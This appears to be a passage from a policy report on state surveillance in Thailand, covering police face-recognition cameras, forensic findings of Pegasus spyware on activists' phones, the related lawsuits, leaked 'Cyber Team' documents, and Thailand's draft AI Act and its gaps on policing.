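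Critics of surveillance in the Deep South fear wrongful arrest and cite the faulty GT200 bomb detectors as a precedent. No documented case seems to exist of police in Thailand arresting the wrong person because of a camera match. Officials reply that officers check the matches. In The Phuket News' *AI cameras land more arrests* (2026), for example, police said they investigated an alert about a wanted person and confirmed the suspect's identity before making the arrest.

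This reply is a good one for warrants and visas, because an identity card or passport should clear most of the 100 people in the example. It is weaker if the officer only compares two photographs, since the software flags people because they look alike. If checks cleared 95 of the 100, police would still arrest five innocent people along with the nine they wanted. They would also have to stop many of the others to see their documents. For the 600 people on the suspicion list, a check confirms who they are but not that they have done anything wrong.

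A mistaken identification would do the most harm in the Deep South, where the security forces can hold a suspect for weeks without charge, so the fear of wrongful arrest is most reasonable there. It is also the region where the public knows least about the cameras.

### Pegasus on activists' phones

The evidence on spyware is much stronger, because people outside the government examined the phones. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets its operator access a phone's messages, photographs and call records, and secretly turn on its microphone and camera.

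On 23 November 2021, Apple began warning iPhone users, including many Thai activists, that state-backed attackers might have targeted them. Some asked for help. iLaw and DigitalReach, a digital rights group, collected data from their phones with their consent, then approached their contacts to look for more victims. Citizen Lab searched the phones' logs for programs and other traces it had linked to Pegasus over six years. Timestamps on some of these gave approximate dates of infection. Citizen Lab counted a phone as infected only when it saw no other plausible explanation.

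As a further check, Citizen Lab gave Amnesty International's Security Lab data from five of the phones without revealing its own findings. Amnesty used a method it had developed independently and found Pegasus on all five.

The attacks the researchers identified were "zero-click", meaning victims did not have to open a link or do anything else. In one method, the attacker sent a PDF through Apple's messaging service, named to look like an animated picture. The iPhone processed the file automatically, which let the attacker take control of part of the system and download more software. Apple later fixed the flaw.

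In July 2022, the investigators reported that they had found 30 victims: 24 activists, three academics and three NGO workers. One was Pornpen Khongkachonkiet of the Cross Cultural Foundation, who had led much of the criticism of the SIM card scheme. Another was iLaw's Yingcheep Atchanont, whose phone was infected ten times. Amnesty's separate check is more valuable because iLaw was investigating an attack on its own staff.

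The count of 30 Pegasus victims is a minimum because the investigators could test only iPhones, some people declined to take part, and others had replaced or reset their phones. iLaw later gave the number as 35. The investigators found people to test through activists' contacts, so the results cannot show whether the operator also used Pegasus against criminals.

### The timing and the likely operator

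The Pegasus infections ran from October 2020 to November 2021, during the protests for reform of the government and monarchy. *Parasite that Smiles*, the companion report by iLaw and DigitalReach, compares the infection dates with the protest calendar. Pegasus infected the student leader Jutatip Sirikhan's phone on 18 March 2021, two days before a large rally, and four people's phones on 23 June, the day before a march marking the anniversary of the 1932 revolution.

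These matches are suggestive but easy to overrate, because protests were so frequent that many random dates would have fallen near one. There were 205 protests in the second half of October 2020 alone. Neither report tested how many matches would occur by chance.

Some individual cases are more convincing. Police tried to take the activist Chonlatit Chottsawas's phone without a warrant, but his lawyer stopped them. Pegasus infected the phone the next day. It also infected the lawyer Arnon Nampa's phone while he was in jail and did not have it. His Facebook account was still active, and iLaw believes the attackers wanted to know who was running it.

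The choice of lesser-known victims is also a clue to who used the spyware. Niraphorn Onnkhaow worked mostly behind the scenes of a student movement, but iLaw counted 14 infections of her phone, more than anyone else's. She was a signatory of the bank account that received the group's donations. Pegasus also infected the phones of three private donors who had never organised a protest or spoken at one. Citizen Lab argued that Thai authorities could easily learn about such financial roles, while a foreign government would find it much harder.

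NSO says it sells Pegasus only to governments. Citizen Lab had found signs of Pegasus operators in Thailand going back to May 2014, and in 2018 it identified an operator that was active only there. Citizen Lab thought it unlikely that another country was responsible, because running such a large campaign abroad would risk exposure. However, it did not conclusively blame the Thai government and could not name an agency. That caution seems right, because a Thai state operator is by far the most likely explanation but the evidence from the phones does not identify one.

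The government's answers have been inconsistent. In November 2021 its spokesman called the reports untrue and said the government respected individual liberties. After the investigators published their findings, a minister admitted in parliament that Thailand used surveillance software in national security and drug cases, without naming the product. Within days he denied that the country used such technology, according to the news site Rappler.

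### The lawsuits

Spyware victims have struggled to get Thai courts to examine their cases. In November 2022, eight of them sued NSO together, but the Civil Court said their circumstances differed and they had to sue separately. The Administrative Court then refused to hear Yingcheep and Arnon's case against nine government agencies, saying it lacked jurisdiction. Their appeal was pending in November 2024, and its outcome is unclear.

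One case reached a verdict. Jatupat Boonpattararaksa, a protest leader whose phone Pegasus had infected three times, sued NSO in July 2023 for 2.5 million baht and the deletion of his data. NSO's general counsel, Shmuel Sunray, testified that the company supplies only governments, does not know whom they target, and cannot see their activity logs without permission. He said it screens customers and ends contracts when they misuse the product.

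The two sides had tried to settle. Jatupat offered to drop the case without payment if NSO disclosed its purchase agreement with the Thai government, which might have identified the agency responsible. Prachatai English reported that NSO instead offered 1.25 million baht, on condition that it admitted no fault and he kept the terms secret.

The court dismissed the case on 21 November 2024. It found that the email address on the Apple warning did not match Jatupat's, and it treated Citizen Lab's letter confirming the infection as hearsay. According to iLaw's *Thai Court Dismisses Spyware Case Against NSO Group, Citing Insufficient Evidence*, the letter did not explain how the researchers had reached their result, and nobody from Citizen Lab testified. John Scott-Railton, a researcher there, had declined to testify because he feared exposing sensitive information. If NSO learned how Citizen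 Lab detects Pegasus, it could make the spyware harder to find.

The Star's *Thai court dismisses activist's suit against Israeli spyware producer* (2024), an Associated Press report, says that NSO welcomed the ruling as confirming a "lack of evidence". The court decided only that Jatupat had not proved his case; it did not find that his phone was free of spyware. Its demand for an expert who could be questioned was fairly ordinary, but the result leaves victims in a bad position because the best evidence comes from researchers who have good reasons to keep their methods secret. Amnesty International, which had independently confirmed the infection, filed a brief supporting Jatupat, but the court still dismissed the suit.

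NSO has fared worse in US courts. A federal court ruled for the messaging company WhatsApp in late 2024, a jury awarded it damages in 2025, and the judge issued a permanent injunction against NSO. NSO has appealed, and the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, filed a brief in the appeal in May 2026 (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). WhatsApp presumably had far more technical evidence than a single activist with an infected phone.

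### The Cyber Team documents

In 2025 an opposition MP, Chayaphon Satondee, revealed leaked documents about a "Cyber Team" under a joint police and military command that included ISOC. The documents listed iLaw, Thai Lawyers for Human Rights and Amnesty among the team's "high-value targets". Unlike the Pegasus findings, they identify the state bodies involved, but this evidence comes from a leak, and no outside group has shown that it examined the targets' devices or accounts.

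JURIST's *Rights group calls on Thailand to end smear campaigns and cyberattacks* cites Chayaphon's figure of 84,641 actions against 85 targets in the 2024 fiscal year. More than half were phishing, which uses fake messages or websites to trick people into giving up information. Another 26,231 were brute-force attempts to guess passwords. The rest were 4,270 spam incidents and 10,044 "reports", which may mean complaints to social media companies about the targets' accounts. The team also allegedly impersonated members of political parties and took screenshots for use in prosecutions.

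These totals count attempts, so they do not show how many accounts the team broke into. A unit reporting on its own work also has a reason to inflate its numbers. Amnesty called on the authorities to investigate and stop the attacks. It is unclear whether the police or army ever accepted that the documents were genuine.

Other evidence makes the leak more plausible. In February 2021, Facebook removed 77 accounts and 72 pages that it linked to ISOC, along with groups and Instagram accounts. In June 2026, the Court of Appeal ordered ISOC to pay 210,000 baht to Angkhana Neelapaijit and Anchana Heemmina, both critics of the SIM card scheme, over online content that damaged their reputations. The court also gave ISOC seven days to remove the material, according to The Online Citizen's *Thai appeal court orders Isoc to compensate two human rights defenders* (2026).

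Yingcheep and two others lost a similar case against the army in the Administrative Court, although he told Prachatai English that the judges had believed them on many points. Angkhana and Anchana sued over material that anyone could read online, which gave them an advantage over Jatupat, who had to prove what spyware had done on his phone.

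## AI ethics guidelines and the draft AI laws

Thailand has no general law on AI, so police cameras and similar systems fall under older laws, chiefly the PDPA, which largely exempts security work. The government has had ethics guidelines for AI since 2019 and has circulated several drafts of an AI law since 2022. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), part of the digital ministry, released the latest version, the Draft AI Act, in July 2026. Under this draft, the cabinet would decide later whether the strictest duties apply to the police.

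### Guidelines without legal force

The digital ministry drafted the first national AI ethics guidelines in 2019, and one of their six principles covers security and privacy. In 2022 the cabinet approved a national AI strategy that runs to 2027. The National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a state research centre, helped write the strategy and later produced the *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) with UNESCO. The guidelines and the strategy create no legal duties, so the police and the army can ignore them, and someone misidentified by a camera could not sue over a breach.

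ETDA has since added practical help through its AI Governance Practice Centre, which writes guidance, monitors risks, trains staff and advises organisations, according to Post Today's *AI Governance Approaches across Industries* (2026). Anont Tanaset, a policy specialist at a government research office, reports in *Governance Meets Reality* (2026) that the centre has also published a playbook for assessing a system's ethical impact and tested how banks cope with attacks on their AI. This help is useful to a bank or hospital that wants to use AI responsibly, but it does little about an agency that does not want to be examined. Post Today's examples of AI governance come from finance, health care, online retail, education and technology, and do not include policing.

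### The ban on live face identification

The earliest draft law was stricter about cameras than the current one appears to be. In October 2022 a government policy office, the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission, asked for comments on a draft royal decree, a form of secondary legislation that the cabinet makes under an act of parliament. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand's Draft AI Regulation* (2023) lists four kinds of AI that it would have banned:

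- systems that covertly influence people through subliminal techniques;
- social scoring;
- systems that access sensitive personal information such as age or disabilities;
- "real-time remote biometric identification in public areas".

The last item describes a live camera that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The Tourist Police began using such cameras in July 2024.

The decree might not have stopped them. Its title referred to AI "service business", so it may have bound the companies that sell such software but not a police force running its own cameras. The four bans also closely resemble those in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Thai officials may have copied the list without firmly intending to restrain the police.

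ETDA wrote a second draft in 2023. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand's draft AI law* gives its title as the Draft Act on the Promotion and Support for National AI Innovation, which makes it fairly clear that the priority was to promote AI innovation. Officials then set out to merge the two drafts into one set of principles, and ETDA took comments on these from 9 May to 23 June 2025.

The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* reports that Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, defended the principles by arguing that Thailand needed a law to manage the effects of AI while supporting innovation. Regulators in each sector would define prohibited and high-risk AI, and developers could reuse personal data under certain conditions. Letting the central bank write the rules for AI in lending, for example, makes sense because it understands lending better than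 a general regulator would. The argument is weaker for surveillance, because it is unclear which regulator would write the rules for the police.

*Thailand's draft AI rules are 'too broad' and raise privacy concerns* (Tun-atiruj, 2025) reports that experts who sent in comments had other objections, including the breadth of the rules, their effect on privacy and the lack of safeguards for medium-risk uses. ETDA seems to have acted on the last objection. According to *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Rajah & Tann, the new draft would require operators of medium-risk systems to take preventive measures and put machine-readable labels on generated content. The firm still found the draft "largely principles-based", with little guidance on which measures would be adequate, so the objection about breadth probably still applies.

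ETDA had planned to take a bill to the cabinet by the end of July 2025. Instead, it published a new draft a year later and held another consultation.

### What the Draft AI Act covers

ETDA released the Draft AI Act on 2 July 2026 and took comments from 9 July to 14 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prohibition of goods and services in Principles of Artificial Intelligence Act*. The fullest English summary is Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The draft would apply to anyone who develops or uses AI in ways that affect people in Thailand, even from abroad. It divides the systems it regulates roughly as follows:

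- prohibited AI, which means subliminal manipulation, unfair large-scale discrimination that results from processing irrelevant data, and any other serious risk that a new national AI committee announces;
- high-risk AI, which means systems that a royal decree designates as affecting national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities;
- AI that needs notification, registration or a licence before use, again under a royal decree;
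- AI that generates or alters images, audio or video, whose developers must add machine-readable marks.

The summary does not include a ban on face identification in public. Tilleke & Gibbins write for business clients and could have left out a clause about the police, but they listed the same ban in 2023, so it would be odd to omit it now. It is unclear when or why officials dropped it. By 2026 the police were using the technology and publicizing the arrests, which would have made a ban awkward. The new committee could restore the ban by announcement, without going back to parliament, but it could presumably lift it just as easily.

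The draft exempts personal and household use, university research approved by an ethics committee, and development work before release. Tilleke & Gibbins list no exemption for the police or the army, so the draft as written is stronger than the PDPA. However, a royal decree could exempt more systems, so the cabinet could exempt the security agencies without a vote in parliament.

An exemption for the army would have a precedent in the EU's AI Act, which excludes military and national security uses but covers the police. The Act bans law enforcement from using live face identification in public, except for purposes such as finding trafficking victims or suspects in serious crimes, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The Thai draft seems to have no similar rules.

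### Applying the draft to Phuket's cameras

Phuket Eye, the provincial police's camera network, shows how much depends on later decisions. If parliament passed the draft unchanged, the main provisions would probably affect the network in this way:

| Provision | When it would apply | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unfair large-scale discrimination | If the software singled people out using irrelevant data | Police would have to stop that use |
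| High-risk duties | If a royal decree named such systems | Police and supplier would have to manage risks and keep people in control |
| Registration or licensing | If a royal decree required it | Police would need to notify a regulator or get its approval |
| Public registry and ethical impact assessment | Probably, because a government agency runs the system | The public could learn that the system exists |
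| Strict liability | If the system caused damage | A victim would not have to prove negligence |

The ban on discrimination would probably not affect ordinary searches for people with arrest warrants. It could matter more in the Deep South, where critics accuse the security forces of ethnic profiling. If software flagged people because they looked Malay, a court would have to decide whether that was "unfair" and whether ethnicity was irrelevant to the search. The army could avoid these questions if the cabinet exempted its systems.

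Policing is not listed as a separate high-risk area, so the cabinet would probably have to treat the cameras as a national security matter for the high-risk rules to apply. If it did, the police would have to set up a risk management system, follow the supplier's instructions, assign capable staff to oversee the software, limit the damage from any incident and report unforeseen risks. They would also have to keep operating logs for at least six months.

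The logs could help someone whom police arrested by mistake. But the police plan to store Phuket Eye's data for no more than 30 days, so the image that would prove a match wrong might be deleted while the log of the alert remains. The summarised duties do not require police to publish error rates or ask a judge before adding a face to a watchlist, so they would offer little to the people on the Tourist Police's suspicion list.

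A public registry would probably be more valuable to outsiders. Tanaset reports that the draft includes a registry and ethical impact assessments for government AI. How much outsiders would learn from them depends on what an entry must contain and whether security agencies can keep their systems off the list.

The draft's boldest rule would make all liable parties jointly responsible for damage, even without intent or negligence. A wrongly arrested person might therefore be able to claim against the software company as well as the police, but would still have to show that the system caused the harm. The defences are force majeure, the victim's own conduct and compliance with an official order. A supplier to the police might use the last defence by arguing, for example, that officers had told it to accept looser matches.

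Fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht. The largest would be only about 5 per cent of the cost of expanding Phuket Eye, and the police would presumably pay it with public money.

Accounts of the enforcement powers differ. Tanaset writes that ETDA could suspend a service or block a system outright. In Tilleke & Gibbins' more detailed account, the regulator would need the minister's approval to ask a court for a suspension, and blocking would also require a court order. Rajah & Tann could not find a single clearly designated regulator. If Tilleke & Gibbins are right, the regulator would need approval from a minister in the government that runs the police before it could ask a court to suspend a police camera system.

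### Labels and online speech

The draft would also affect ordinary people who post online. Anyone who puts AI-generated content into a public system would have to disclose that AI made or altered it if the content concerned national security, elections, investments, food or drugs, impersonation or illegal acts. This is reasonable for a fake video of a banker recommending shares, but more worrying for political satire, because Thai authorities have often interpreted national security broadly. An activist who posted an unlabelled AI cartoon of a general might break the rule even if nobody mistook it for a photograph. It is unclear whether the draft protects parody or whether individuals would face the same fines as companies.

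Platforms would have to verify AI content, display labels and provide a way to report violations. The 24-hour rule of the Computer Crime Act already gives them good reason to delete doubtful posts, and these duties could give them more. Requiring a court order to block an AI system offers some protection, though courts have upheld a political block before.

### Who gets to fill in the details

Tun-atiruj (2026), in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*, notes that the draft leaves many of the main duties to royal decrees and regulators' guidance. The argument for this is that AI changes faster than parliament can legislate, while the cabinet can update a decree fairly quickly. For example, a list of high-risk systems written in 2022 would have missed much of what companies sell today.

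Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of the securities regulator who did not draft the bill, favoured an even slower approach. In Post Today's *Pachara Proposes Four Ways to Regulate AI* (2026), he argued that Thailand should not rush into a strict law like the EU's. He wanted officials to study the effects before drafting, because a broad definition of AI would cover harmless systems and a narrow one would miss dangerous ones. In the meantime, he said, existing laws could deal with problems such as cloned voices in scams and discrimination in hiring. He also proposed that companies, academics and civil society help review the rules regularly.

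Pachara is probably right about scams and hiring, because existing laws apply to the people who cause the harm. His approach would do little about state surveillance, because the main existing law exempts the agencies concerned. Flexibility works well when the body writing the rules has no stake in the outcome, but here the cabinet would decide how strictly to regulate the government's own police and army. Parliament could reduce this risk by classifying police face identification as high-risk in the act and leaving newer technologies to decrees.

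A separate proposal on data sharing could matter as much to surveillance as the AI bill. The Big Data Institute, a state body, took comments on it from 31 July to 31 August 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins explain that one agency could request data from another through a central system, and the other would have to answer within 90 days. The agency holding the data would have to consider whether the request was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and a committee would settle disputes. If the telecoms regulator holds the face photographs of SIM card customers, for example, the police could request them through this system. That might be better than an informal request that nobody outside the two agencies sees, but it would also make it easier to turn photographs taken for verification into a database for identification.

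### Support for a law and doubts about free AI

Human rights advocates see some value in the AI bill. The Human Rights Assembly, an annual forum, discussed AI on 27 August 2026, two weeks after the consultation closed. According to The Active's *Building an AI Ecosystem That Respects Human Rights* (2026), participants planned to push for the bill as a way to assess risks and establish who is responsible for them. This is understandable, since even a weak law would be more useful to them than voluntary guidelines.

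The Consumers Council, a national consumer body, raised a more immediate concern about TH-AI Passport, a government scheme that gives people free access to premium AI services. It warned that users would be giving up data in return for this access. Bangkokbiznews' *Consumers Council Urges People to Check Six Rights before Joining TH-AI Passport* (2026) reports that the council advised people to find out what data the scheme collects, who receives it and how long they keep it, and to be especially careful with uploaded files and chat histories.

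This advice is sound because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and politics. The scheme could also interest investigators, who can already demand customer records under the Computer Crime Act. The council warned of a risk but did not accuse anyone of misusing the data.

In June 2026 the People's Party leader, Natthaphong Ruengpanyawut, alleged irregularities in the TH-AI Passport's 1.6 billion baht budget, and his shadow cabinet called on the prime minister to cancel the project. RYT9's *Shadow Cabinet Urges State to Cancel TH-AI Passport* reports that the party wanted to spend the money on building a Thai AI industry instead of buying services from abroad. The government seems to have gone ahead, since in late August the Consumers Council was still advising people on how to sign up.

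### Where the bill stands

After the consultation, ETDA has to review the comments and consult other agencies before the ministry can send the bill to the cabinet. The bill had probably not reached the cabinet by 20 October, when the cabinet reviewed 39 bills it had already approved. Bangkokbiznews' *Cabinet Acknowledges Status of 39 Bills* (2026) lists all seven that had not yet reached parliament, and the AI bill is not among them. The article names only some of the 32 that had, but the AI bill is very unlikely to have reached parliament by then because it was still open for comment in mid-August.

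On 18 November, Post Today still described ETDA as pushing the bill forward. Rajah & Tann put the usual estimate for enactment at six to 24 months, so the bill could become law between early 2027 and mid-2028. The rules on risk and supervision would take effect 180 days after publication, and police cameras would count as high-risk only once the cabinet issued a decree covering them.
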